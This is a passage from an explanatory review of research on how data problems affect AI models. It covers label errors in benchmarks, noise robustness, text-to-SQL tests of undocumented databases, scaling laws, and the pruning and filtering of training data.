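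A count of significant differences gives little information about their size. In one of the paper's examples, replacing extreme values in brain-wave recordings raised a simple model's accuracy from 63.4 to 66.8 percent. In another, which used the same recordings but allowed a choice of seven models, accuracy rose from 86.2 to 95.6 percent. A firm would probably notice the second improvement but might miss the first.

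### Errors in the answer key

Public test sets have label errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in ten collections of images, text and sound that researchers use to compare models. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to flag doubtful labels and showed each flagged example to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

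On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent for a collection of handwritten digits to about 10 percent for one of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about 6 percent of the 50,000 test images had wrong labels. These are minimum figures because the model missed some errors. When experts also examined ImageNet photographs that the model had not flagged, the estimate rose to nearly 20 percent. In more than half of the unflagged errors, however, both labels fitted because the photograph showed two things.

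Only 51 percent of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. That helps to explain the poor results for automatic correction in CleanML, which used cleanlab, a program based on the same method. A tool that changes every label it doubts will spoil many good ones, and the human check is what makes the method safe. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cleanlab, a company named after the program, so they had an interest in showing that label errors matter.)

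Correcting the ImageNet labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, although people often cite the study as proof that label errors put the wrong model at the top. The ranking reversed only when the researchers scored the models only on the mislabelled images. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

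How much this matters depends on how common such images are. Suppose a large model gets 80 percent of ordinary images right and 30 percent of mislabelled ones, judged by the corrected labels, while a small model gets 78 and 55 percent. If 3 percent of the images are mislabelled, the large model scores 78.5 percent overall and the small one 77.3. If 10 percent are mislabelled, the small model scores higher, with 75.7 percent against 75. Northcutt and colleagues did this calculation for real models by removing correctly labelled images from the test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9 to about 9 percent.

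Company records could easily have that many errors, so the warning is relevant to firms. But the selection of images may exaggerate the effect. The researchers used ResNet-50 to find the doubtful ImageNet labels and showed its prediction to the human checkers as the alternative. This gave similarly built models, including ResNet-18, an advantage on these images. The researchers also leave open whether the large models learned the mistakes from the training labels or from years of tuning against the same test.

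### Why deep networks survive random errors

People can train models on photographs and captions gathered from the internet despite errors in the labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many label errors neural networks can tolerate. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, they added 100 images with labels drawn at random. The best network still recognised over 90 percent of the digits in a test with correct labels. On a harder collection of small photographs, with ten random labels for every correct one, another network classified 85 percent correctly.

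The correct label can still be the most common one when nearly all the labels are random. Of 100 random labels for pictures of a 3, about ten will be "3" by chance, and about ten will be each of the other digits. Adding one correct label brings "3" to about 11. During training, the program averages the adjustments from a batch of examples before it changes the parameters. The adjustments from wrong labels point in nine different directions and roughly cancel, while those from the small surplus of correct labels all point the same way. Rolnick and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for how networks learn from such noisy data. Networks trained with larger batches did tolerate more noise, as one would expect if this is right.

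Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a theoretical version of the result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Suppose there are K categories and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other categories. An example then has the right label with probability 1 − *e*, and each wrong label with probability *e*/(K − 1). The right label is the most likely one as long as *e* is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50 percent for two categories and 90 percent for ten. Below that limit, and with unlimited data, certain kinds of deep network become as accurate as any model could be. In the digit experiment, about 89 percent of the labels were wrong, just under the limit for ten categories.

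Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. A telephone company might have records of 10,000 customers on monthly contracts and 10,000 on annual ones, with the monthly customers much more likely to leave. The table compares the true figures with two kinds of faulty records.

| Records | Monthly contracts: "left" | Annual contracts: "left" | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4,000 (40%) | 1,000 (10%) | 0 |
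| A fifth of all labels flipped at random | 4,400 (44%) | 2,600 (26%) | 4,000 |
| Most monthly customers who left recorded as "stayed" | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) | 3,500 |

The random errors affect leavers and stayers alike. Of the 4,000 monthly customers who left, 800 become "stayed", and of the 6,000 who stayed, 1,200 become "left". The gap between the two contracts shrinks from 30 points to 18, but a model would still learn that monthly customers are more likely to leave. This requires a large sample. With 10,000 customers in each group, chance typically moves the gap by less than one point. With ten in each group, it moves the gap by about 21 points, enough to hide or reverse it. Even in the large sample, the errors cancel only in part, so the estimates of risk would be wrong. The company would think that 26 percent of its annual customers leave when 10 percent do.

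In the last row there are fewer errors, but they all go the same way. Perhaps monthly customers cancel by telephone and the call centre does not update the records. The model learns that annual customers are the riskier group, the opposite of the truth, and records of two million customers with the same fault would teach it the same thing. (Errors in which customers get into the records at all behave in a similar way.)

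Rolnick and colleagues tested a milder form of this by making some wrong labels more common than others. The networks still worked when the right label was the most common by only a small margin, but failed when a wrong label became equally common. The experiments also favored the volume claim, because they added bad labels without removing any good ones. Even so, networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90 percent on the digits, a network needed 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in all) with ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 (510,000 in all) with 50. For the same quantity of data, clean labels always gave better results.

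Enough extra data can make up for random errors, but not for systematic errors, which favour a particular wrong answer. Most of the errors found in the ten public test sets were systematic, such as mistaking one animal for a similar one.

#### Whether larger models cope better

Larger networks tolerated random labels better. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the simplest network in Rolnick and colleagues' tests recognised 40 percent of the digits, and the best one recognised 91 percent. But in Northcutt and colleagues' tests, the larger models reproduced systematic mistakes most faithfully. A more powerful model finds more of the patterns in its data, including mistakes that a clerk makes consistently. Using a neural network doesn't make cleaning unnecessary either. Li and colleagues compared a small neural network trained on uncleaned tables with the best conventional model trained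 on cleaned ones. When the fault was wrong labels, the conventional model did better in 11 of 13 cases and worse in none.

These experiments used image networks and models for tables, so their results may not apply to the language models that most firms now buy. The explanation for random errors still suggests where a language model would be vulnerable. Wrong labels cancel out when there are thousands of examples to average over, but a firm that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred letters has far fewer. A chatbot that answers from the staff handbook may read only two or three passages, and if one of them comes from an old edition, there are too few others to average out the error. A better model might detect that the passages disagree, but it can't determine which edition is in force unless the documents include that information.

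### From a worse score to a decision

These experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when its data has faults, but none of them studies how managers decide whether to use the model. A firm making that decision has to compare the model trained on faulty data with whatever it does now. Suppose the telephone company has 1,000 customers, of whom 200 are about to leave, and it can call only 200. Calling at random would reach about 40 of the leavers. If a model trained on clean records would find 120, and one trained on the company's actual records finds 100, the gain over random calling falls from 80 to 60. The faults have removed a quarter of the model's benefit, but the company should probably still use it, though a hospital might reject a cancer detector over a smaller loss.

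The firm can also repair the data or choose a training method that allows for the faults. *Handling imperfection*, by Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues, classifies the many techniques for doing so. With these techniques, a firm can use AI despite the faults, but at an added cost that a small firm without specialists may be unable to afford.

Bad data can, however, stop a project even when the model is good. When Budach and colleagues left the training data clean and put errors into 40 percent of the telephone company's test labels, a good model appeared to do worse than always giving the most common answer. A team that trusted that test would scrap the model. Its managers might later tell a pollster, correctly, that poor data had kept them from using AI, but they needed a few hundred carefully checked test labels rather than a clean database.

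## Experiments with data that lacks an explanation

Some data cannot be understood because nobody wrote down what the columns and codes mean. Computer scientists have measured how much harder data are to use without such an explanation, mostly by having language models answer questions about databases.

Most company databases accept questions only in SQL, a formal language for selecting, combining and counting records. In the usual experiment, a model receives a question in plain English and a list of the tables and columns, and must write an SQL query that answers it. The experimenters count the query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. A set of such questions with their reference queries is called a benchmark. The experimenters can then add an explanation of the data, change nothing else, and measure how much the score rises.

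### One column, four readings

Suppose the telephone company has a table of 10,000 customers with a column named "st_cd", which holds 1 for 6,200 customers, 2 for 2,900 and 9 for 900. A manager asks how many active customers the company has. A model can easily write `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE st_cd = 1`, but nothing in the table shows that 1 means active.

| What st_cd might mean | Customers to count | Answer |
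|---|---|---|
| Status: 1 active, 2 suspended, 9 closed | Code 1 | 6,200 |
| Status: 1 closed, 2 active, 9 unknown | Code 2 | 2,900 |
| Status: 1 active, 2 active but behind with payments, 9 closed | Codes 1 and 2 | 9,100 |
| Store: 1 high street, 2 website, 9 call centre | Unknown | The column cannot answer the question |

Each of the three possible queries runs without an error and returns a believable number, so the manager gets no warning if the chosen query is wrong. One line of metadata defining the three codes would show which query is right. Checking the values would not help, because they are all correct. Adding rows would not help either, because the codes would be just as ambiguous in a table of ten million customers.

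### The first measurements

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BIRD, with 12,751 questions about 95 databases. The benchmark also includes the background knowledge needed to answer the questions, such as the fact that "pos = C" marks a center in a table of basketball players. About 70 percent of the questions required an explanation of what the values in the database stand for.

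OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 34.9 percent of the test questions correctly without the background knowledge and 54.9 percent with it. People who took the same test went from 72.4 to 93.0 percent. Both gained about 20 points, while T5-Base, a much weaker model, gained only six. People without the background knowledge still did better than GPT-4 with it, which means that in 2023 a lack of skill held GPT-4 back more than a lack of background knowledge did.

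The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary documentation would help. BIRD supplied background knowledge matched to each question, but a company's list of codes may run to hundreds of pages, and the model has to find the right line. The gap between scores with and without such knowledge may also have narrowed as systems improved. According to BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, an IBM system in May 2024 scored 57.1 percent without the supplied knowledge and 67.9 percent with it, a difference of about 11 points.

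The other early experiment used an insurance database. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about claims and policies. They gave it either the table definitions or a knowledge graph, which described the business concepts and the links between them. Software connected the graph to the tables. Accuracy rose from 16.7 percent with the table definitions to 54.2 percent with the knowledge graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, it rose from zero to more than a third.

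Some of this gain, which people often quote as the value of metadata, may come from a change in query language, because GPT-4 wrote its queries in a different language, SPARQL, when it had the knowledge graph. The database was also small, with 13 of the insurance model's 199 tables and a few rows in each, and its table names, such as "Claim_Amount", were already readable. GPT-4 mainly lacked knowledge of how the tables fitted together and which of two similar columns to use. When asked for claim numbers, for example, it returned the database's internal identifier instead of the number that staff use, which was in another column. All three researchers worked at data.world, whose platform ran the knowledge graph, so they had an interest in the outcome.

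### Public databases and private ones

Later benchmarks use databases closer to the size of a large company's. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 632 tasks, some of which need queries of more than 100 lines. The best system at the time, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, completed 21.3 percent. Most later competition has been on a version named Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions and an average of 812 columns per database. By the end of May 2026, the top two scores on the official leaderboard (XLANG Lab, *Spider 2.0*) were 90.3 and 86.3 percent.

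Better models account for much of the rise. A program called ReFoRCE, which looks through the columns before writing a query, scored 31 percent with o1-preview and 63 percent with OpenAI's later model o3. Some of the rise may come from fairer scoring. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) explains that many tasks turned out to have several valid queries with different correct results, and that the maintainers kept revising the scoring to accept them.

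A score of 90 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow shows that AI systems can work with very large, documented databases, but it does not show that they can manage without explanations. XLANG Lab describes Spider 2.0-Snow as including "well-prepared database metadata and documentation". Lei and colleagues took the databases from public collections and the queries from tutorials and open projects, where people explain their data because they want strangers to use it.

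Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) built the *BEAVER* benchmark from three private databases, which they obtained from the IT department of an academic institution, a research laboratory's computing team and a residential building. The tables have names like "FCLT_ROOMS", and the links between them are often undeclared. The best result on the current version is 11.4 percent, for ReFoRCE with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5.2 reached 10.8 percent. For comparison, systems using the older GPT-4o score about 82 percent on BIRD. The models tested on BEAVER date from 2025 or earlier, so today's would probably do better.

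One question is about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by key, so a model has to look in another table to learn that the Stata building is number 32. A careful newcomer could work out this undocumented code.

Chen and colleagues tested how much such obstacles matter by giving the models the right tables, links, columns and codes, along with a breakdown of the question into steps. GPT-5.2's score rose from 10.8 to 30.1 percent, so seven in ten answers were still wrong. Complicated questions were a bigger obstacle in these databases than unexplained codes. Averaged over the models, ReFoRCE answered 32 percent of the simple questions that required local knowledge, but only 7 percent of the complicated ones that required none.

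Only 254 of BEAVER's 9,128 questions come directly from the organisations' query logs. GPT-5.2 drafted the rest from patterns in those logs, and experts checked them. ReFoRCE scored about the same on the real questions (8.2 percent) as on the synthetic ones (9.5 percent), which reduces the concern that the synthetic questions are unrepresentative.

### Rules that nobody put in the table

To answer a question such as "How much did revenue grow between fiscal years 2024 and 2025?", someone has to know when the company's fiscal year begins and which sales it counts as revenue. Even a full list of codes would not include these rules. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such rules in *EntSQL*, using 1,066 questions from the logs of company departments such as finance and human resources. On a sample of 212 questions, they compared human experts with Claude Code, Anthropic's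 coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Who answered | Question and table definitions only | With a long company document | With just the relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

Having the missing rules raised the experts' score by 50 points, so the lack of those rules was most of their problem. The long document helped much less, although it covered the same business rules and typically ran to only a few thousand words. A firm can therefore have the right documentation and get little from it if people have to search a manual for the relevant sentence.

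The rules raised Claude Code's score by only 14 points. Even with the relevant rules, it failed four times in five, so better documentation alone would not have made it reliable on these questions. Many of them need very long queries. Across the full benchmark, its score with the rules fell from 34 percent where the reference query was short to 10 percent where it was long.

Newer models have done far better on a different test. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, gave agents access to the sales, support and document systems of a simulated company. On 27 questions whose rules appeared in the question or in a company document, the four strongest models, among them Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each got between 22 and 25 right. They could write and run their own programs. Without this ability, GPT-6 Astra got only 8 right. The simulated records are tidier than those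 of a real finance department, so the result does not overturn the one from EntSQL. It does suggest that, once somebody has stated the rules, better models and tools can quickly reduce the remaining difficulty.

### Agents that write the missing explanation

A model that can search a database might also be able to document its data. Software can count the values in each column, examine samples and draft a description. *RubikSQL-HB* (2026) presents a system that does this before anyone asks a question and stores the descriptions alongside any existing documentation. Other agents then use these descriptions when writing queries.

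*SEED* (2025) makes the strongest case for this approach. It argues that, apart from arithmetic, the background knowledge supplied with BIRD is not really external, because a system can derive it from the table definitions, sample values and description files. Using the description files weakens the argument somewhat, because people wrote them to explain abbreviated names and codes, so a system that reads them still relies on metadata.

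Old queries are another source. If the telephone company's analysts have written "st_cd = 1" into every report on active customers for ten years, they have unintentionally recorded what the code means. *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that learns such unwritten rules from past experience with a database. The system stores each rule with the tables, columns or SQL commands it applies to, so an agent receives the rule only when it is relevant.

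The benefit of organizing this knowledge is uncertain. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports an experiment on 300 BEAVER questions that compared raw past queries with reference cards distilled from them. The cards alone did no better than the raw queries. Supplying both gave the highest score, but the differences were too small to be conclusive with 300 questions, and the combination also gave the model more text to read.

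#### Records that contradict one another

Gruenbaum and colleagues also wrote eight questions for which the obvious record is wrong. In one, the agent must say what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support request, up to 15. The agent has to find that promise among 3,506 calls, then count the months in the support system. The correct discount is the full 15 percent.

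The best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models never got more than 6 right. The hardest questions required choosing between similar records. For example, one customer had received three renewal offers and signed one, and only the dates showed which offer was still valid on the day of signing. On two such questions, the agents together gave one correct answer in more than 70 attempts.

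This is a harder form of the problem of the staff handbook with several editions. The agent has to find the documents, recognise that they conflict, and work out which one counts. A firm could spare it that work by marking the signed offer as signed. Eon's own staff designed the test, and eight questions about one invented company cannot show how often real records conflict. But the failures are informative, because the same agents did well when the rules were explicit.

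### Mistakes in the reference answers

The scores so far depend on the reference queries being right, and many are not. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8 percent of a 498-question subset of BIRD and in 62.8 percent of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. Their count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. They then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7 to +31 percent. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent correct and moved from seventh place to first.

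In an earlier analysis of the same BIRD subset, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, the same four researchers traced 152 of the faulty questions, or about three in ten of all questions in the subset, to a poor understanding of the data or the table definitions. BIRD's makers had tested the people who wrote the queries and had two of them work on each question independently, but these people still misread tables in databases they had not created.

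Some of the metadata was wrong too. In a database of Californian schools, the column "rtype" separates schools from school districts, but the annotators labelled it "unuseful", so queries about schools also counted districts. Another note equated grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. A model that followed this note would match the faulty reference answer, while one that left out kindergarten would be marked wrong. So some of the benefit of background knowledge in BIRD may come from teaching models the annotators' mistakes, though errors of domain knowledge affected only 28 of the 498 questions.

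The 90 percent score on Spider 2.0-Snow also seems odd given an error rate of 63 percent. The most likely explanation is that Jin and colleagues examined the August 2025 version of the answers, which the maintainers revised that October. A faulty query can also return the right result by chance.

Jin and colleagues' method is evidence that agents can check data. They built a reviewing agent on o3 that tests each reference query step by step against the database and reports any problems. Human experts agreed with 83 percent of its objections on BIRD and 89 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow. Those rates are less impressive than they sound, because more than half of the questions had faults, so objecting at random would have been right about half the time. Stronger evidence is that the agent had 42 percent more confirmed findings than an earlier team of human experts, although it missed about one in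 seven of the errors that team had reported. The agent proposed corrections, but people made the final decisions. The same arrangement would suit a company that still employs someone who can judge whether an objection is right.

### What a search cannot recover

An agent could work out much of what "st_cd" means if the telephone company also has a table of bills. Suppose customers with a 9 have received no bills since the date in another column, while those with a 2 get bills but make no calls. The agent can reasonably conclude that 9 means closed and 2 means suspended. It might do in minutes what once took an analyst days, and capable agents have most weakened the complaint about unintelligible data in cases like this.

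An agent cannot tell from the bills whether the company counts suspended customers as active. The sales director may include them and the finance director may leave them out, and neither may have written this down, so the agent has to ask. *BIRD-INTERACT* tests this ability with a simulated user, and the model decides when to explore the database and when to ask the user. Getting an answer is harder in a real company, because the person who knows may have retired, and two departments may give different answers. Management then has to choose a definition, because there is no agreed one for the agent to discover.

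Some distinctions were never recorded. If clerks used 9 both for customers who switched to a competitor and for customers who died, the 900 closed accounts do not show which customers did which, and the clerks will not remember. The online shop that never stored which products were on the screen has the same problem. A better model cannot recover this information unless some other record contains a trace of it. Every hidden fact in Gruenbaum and colleagues' test had left such a trace, because they needed an exact answer to grade against. Even a perfect score on that test would therefore not show that agents can cope when no trace exists.

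An agent that documents data automatically can do harm in this situation. If it guesses that code 9 means "switched to competitor" and enters the guess in the company's data dictionary, the next employee or agent will have no reason to doubt it. The company can limit the damage by having the agent mark each description as documented, inferred or unknown, and give its evidence. To get the missing reasons, the company has to start recording why customers leave and wait for new cases to accumulate.

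## Experiments on the amount of data

For more than twenty years, computer scientists have tested whether more data helps by training the same models on ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many examples. The extra data has usually improved the models' scores, but the gains shrink as the dataset grows and depend a good deal on which data the researchers add.

### The case for volume

In 2001, most language-processing researchers trained their programs on a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested several learning methods on orders of magnitude more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", and accuracy kept rising as the amount of text grew. Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because any well-edited sentence containing "than" already contains the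 right answer. Today's language models get most of their labels the same way, since they learn to predict the next word, which is already in the text. A bank cannot label fraudulent transactions this way, because somebody has to investigate which ones were fraudulent.

Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, turned this experience into a general argument. Their example was a collection of a trillion words that Google had released in 2006, with counts of every sequence up to five words long. It came from unfiltered web pages and contained many broken sentences and spelling mistakes, so in some ways it was a step backwards from the carefully prepared Brown Corpus of one million words. They thought its size more than made up for that. The spelling mistakes did little harm because correct spellings far outnumbered wrong ones. In a post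 of the same title on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) urged researchers to stop trying to write "extremely elegant theories" and use data instead.

Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained a network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images from an internal Google collection, and on the full 300 million. They then measured how well each version learned to locate objects in other photographs. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling produced about the same gain. The first tripling required 20 million extra images, the next 70 million and the last 200 million.

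About a fifth of the labels in that collection were wrong, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). The experiment is therefore good evidence that volume can make up for many errors. But the total size of a collection doesn't show how many examples each category has. This one had two million images of flowers, while more than 2,000 of its 18,291 categories had fewer than 20 images each. Similarly, a bank with a million transactions may have only forty cases of the fraud it wants to detect.

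### The power law

Companies that train language models want to know in advance how much they will gain from more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the training texts ran from 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This formula summarises the results:

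L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of 50 percent, the loss for that token is 0.69, and at 10 percent it is 2.3. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how "She was born in" will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. This last term is a power law, which means that cutting it by a given percentage always requires multiplying the amount of text by the same factor.

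To halve the data term, a developer has to multiply D by 2^(1/β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28, which means about 12 times as much text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) questioned that figure in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got a β of 0.366, which lowers the factor to about 6.6. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding had added to the error. Given the margin of error in the new estimate, the factor could plausibly be anything from 5.5 to 8.4.

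The next table applies the corrected formula to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Loss that more data could remove | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 trillion | 0.175 | 2.073 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.04. Even with infinite text, the loss would not fall below about 1.90. Of that, 1.82 is E, which more text of the same kind does not reduce.

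Small differences in loss can still matter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing power as training Gopher, an earlier model four times the size, on a quarter as much text. The corrected formula predicts a difference of only about 0.02 between their losses, but on an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent of the questions right and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla's training also differed in a few details, but the result clearly supports the volume claim. Many developers had been building models too big for the amount of text they used.

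*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's forecasts got worse the further they extrapolated to larger training runs. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the later stage in which developers teach the model to solve problems and write code.

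An ordinary company's data have a counterpart to E, a floor on prediction error that more records cannot lower. Suppose the telephone company tries to predict which customers will leave using only their age and monthly bill. Two customers of the same age with the same bill will often behave differently, and records of another million customers will not change that. A new column, such as whether the customer has an unresolved complaint, might separate them. The company would then have lowered the floor by recording more about each customer.

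### Choosing which examples to keep

The formula counts every token equally, although some examples improve a model more than others. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued that adding data helps so little because many examples in a large collection repeat information found in the rest. The thousandth photograph of a black swan in profile, for example, adds very little. They therefore ranked training images from easy to hard, trained networks on only part of each collection, and compared them with networks trained on random selections.

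With the best rankings, they could drop 20 percent of ImageNet, the large photograph collection from the label-error study, and lose almost no accuracy. They could drop even more when a network had already learned from a bigger collection. When they fine-tuned such a network on a well-chosen tenth of a smaller data set, it did at least as well as one fine-tuned on the whole set. Their theory also predicts that with a perfect ranking, error can fall exponentially, so that each fixed number of extra examples cuts it by the same percentage. That is much faster than a power law. In the experiments, error did fall faster than the power law over the range they tested.

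Which examples to keep depends on how many there are. The networks learned more from hard examples when data was plentiful, because the easy ones were redundant. With little data, it was better to keep the easy, typical examples, since a model that has not learned the general pattern does not benefit from training on exceptions. A firm with 2,000 records should therefore be wary of advice to concentrate on its most unusual cases.

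The method depends heavily on the ranking. Most of the rankings that worked on small collections did poorly on ImageNet. All of the rankings also worsened the imbalance between categories, and Sorscher and colleagues had to limit this to keep accuracy up. In a company's records, fraud might be the category that loses too many examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples one by one are generally unsuitable when 30 percent or less of the data is kept.

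Pruning also does little to reduce the need to collect data, because someone has to gather the full dataset before pruning it. But it can reduce the labelling needed. Sorscher and colleagues designed a ranking method that needs no labels. It groups similar images and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. A firm could use a similar method to decide which records its experts should label.

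### One training recipe, many filters

Developers of language models usually start from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. Their choices about what to keep are hard to compare because their models and training methods also differ. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) solved this by holding everything except the data constant. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, set a standard training method for each of five scales, and scored the finished models on 53 tasks. Their first 416 experiments compared ways of extracting, cleaning and selecting text.

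The most useful step was scoring each page with a simple classifier, a program that rates how much the page resembles a set of good examples. The table shows results for models with seven billion parameters. The score covers 22 of the tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

| What the classifier looked for | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text like instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
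| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Text like a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | 10% | 37.5 |
| Text like Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Text like popular web pages | 10% | 34.7 |
| No classifier (RefinedWeb, a collection cleaned by fixed rules) | | 36.9 |

Changing the classifier's examples of good text moved the score by up to six points, with the model, training and number of tokens held fixed. Filtering for text like Wikipedia's, which is carefully edited, did no better than using no classifier. The best results came from using a set of instructions with answers and posts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, probably because the tests also consist largely of questions. Human judgments of quality were of little use for choosing pages. These results fit Wang and Strong's definition of quality as fitness for use, since the quality of a page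 depended on what the model had to do.

The team then compared its filtered collection with FineWeb-Edu, another respected collection, by training a model of the same size on 280 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the team's collection scored 48.9, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. A model trained for longer, on 2.6 trillion tokens, got 64 percent on the 57-subject exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 66 percent, but training it took 6.6 times as much computing power. The comparison with Llama is less direct because the two models differ in more than their data.

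Even adding good material can lower a model's score. When the team added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and computer code to their best collection, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same sources raised the score when mixed into poorly filtered web text. The team could not study how much scores vary between runs, so a gap of a point may mean little. They also trained no model larger than seven billion parameters.

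### When strict filtering costs too much

The DataComp-LM team's final collection contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of what they started with. Filtering this heavily is sensible for a developer who has only enough computing power to train on a few trillion tokens. A developer with more computing power will use up the best pages and must then either repeat them or train on worse ones.

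*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this trade-off by keeping the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of a web collection. The strictest filter worked best at small computing budgets, and progressively lighter filters worked best as budgets grew. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise concludes that filters help mainly by removing bad text at scale, and that a tiny selection of the best text lacks variety.

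In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version until more training stopped helping. The smallest model always did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

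Researchers also added junk to the training data on purpose. In one test, they shuffled the words in extra web pages and added up to eight times as much of this text as normal text. A 330-million-parameter model performed better with the shuffled pages than without them, except in the most extreme mixture. A shuffled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models, presumably because a model can recognise gibberish from its opening and keep what it learns from it separate from what it learns from normal text.

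The result supports skipping data cleaning less than it seems to. In the strictest case, the filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read repeatedly, so the experiment applies to developers who have run out of good text. With larger samples, models needed much more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that reaching that point with the full 240 trillion tokens would take about 10^30 calculations, some 2,000 times as many as the largest current training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, a 24,000th of the total.

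Mohri and colleagues also expect false statements to harm a model in a way that gibberish does not. A model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital, because the sentence looks like any true one. They had another model check web pages related to four exam subjects, and pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. Company records can't be relied on to have such a majority, because true entries can be outnumbered by systematic errors like those of the call centre that left departed customers marked "stayed".

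### A formula with quality in it

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) tried to quantify the trade-off between the amount of data and its quality. They added a quality score Q to the formula, making its last term B/(D^β Q^γ). Q is the share of undamaged texts, and γ measures how much quality matters. To estimate γ, they trained small models on three amounts of text at seven levels of quality, from 100 to 50 percent, and repeated each combination three times. They damaged texts for the language model by replacing half the tokens with random ones, and texts for a second task, English-to-German translation, by blanking out half the tokens.

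The estimates of γ were 0.40 for the language model and 0.17 for translation, and Subramanyam and colleagues read these low figures as a sign of robustness. But β was also low, at 0.40 and 0.25, and the ratio γ/β determines how much extra data is needed to make up for the damage. If half the texts are damaged, the language model needs twice as much text to reach the same loss, and the translation model needs 1.6 times as much. The damaged texts therefore contributed almost nothing to the language model, although they did no lasting harm.

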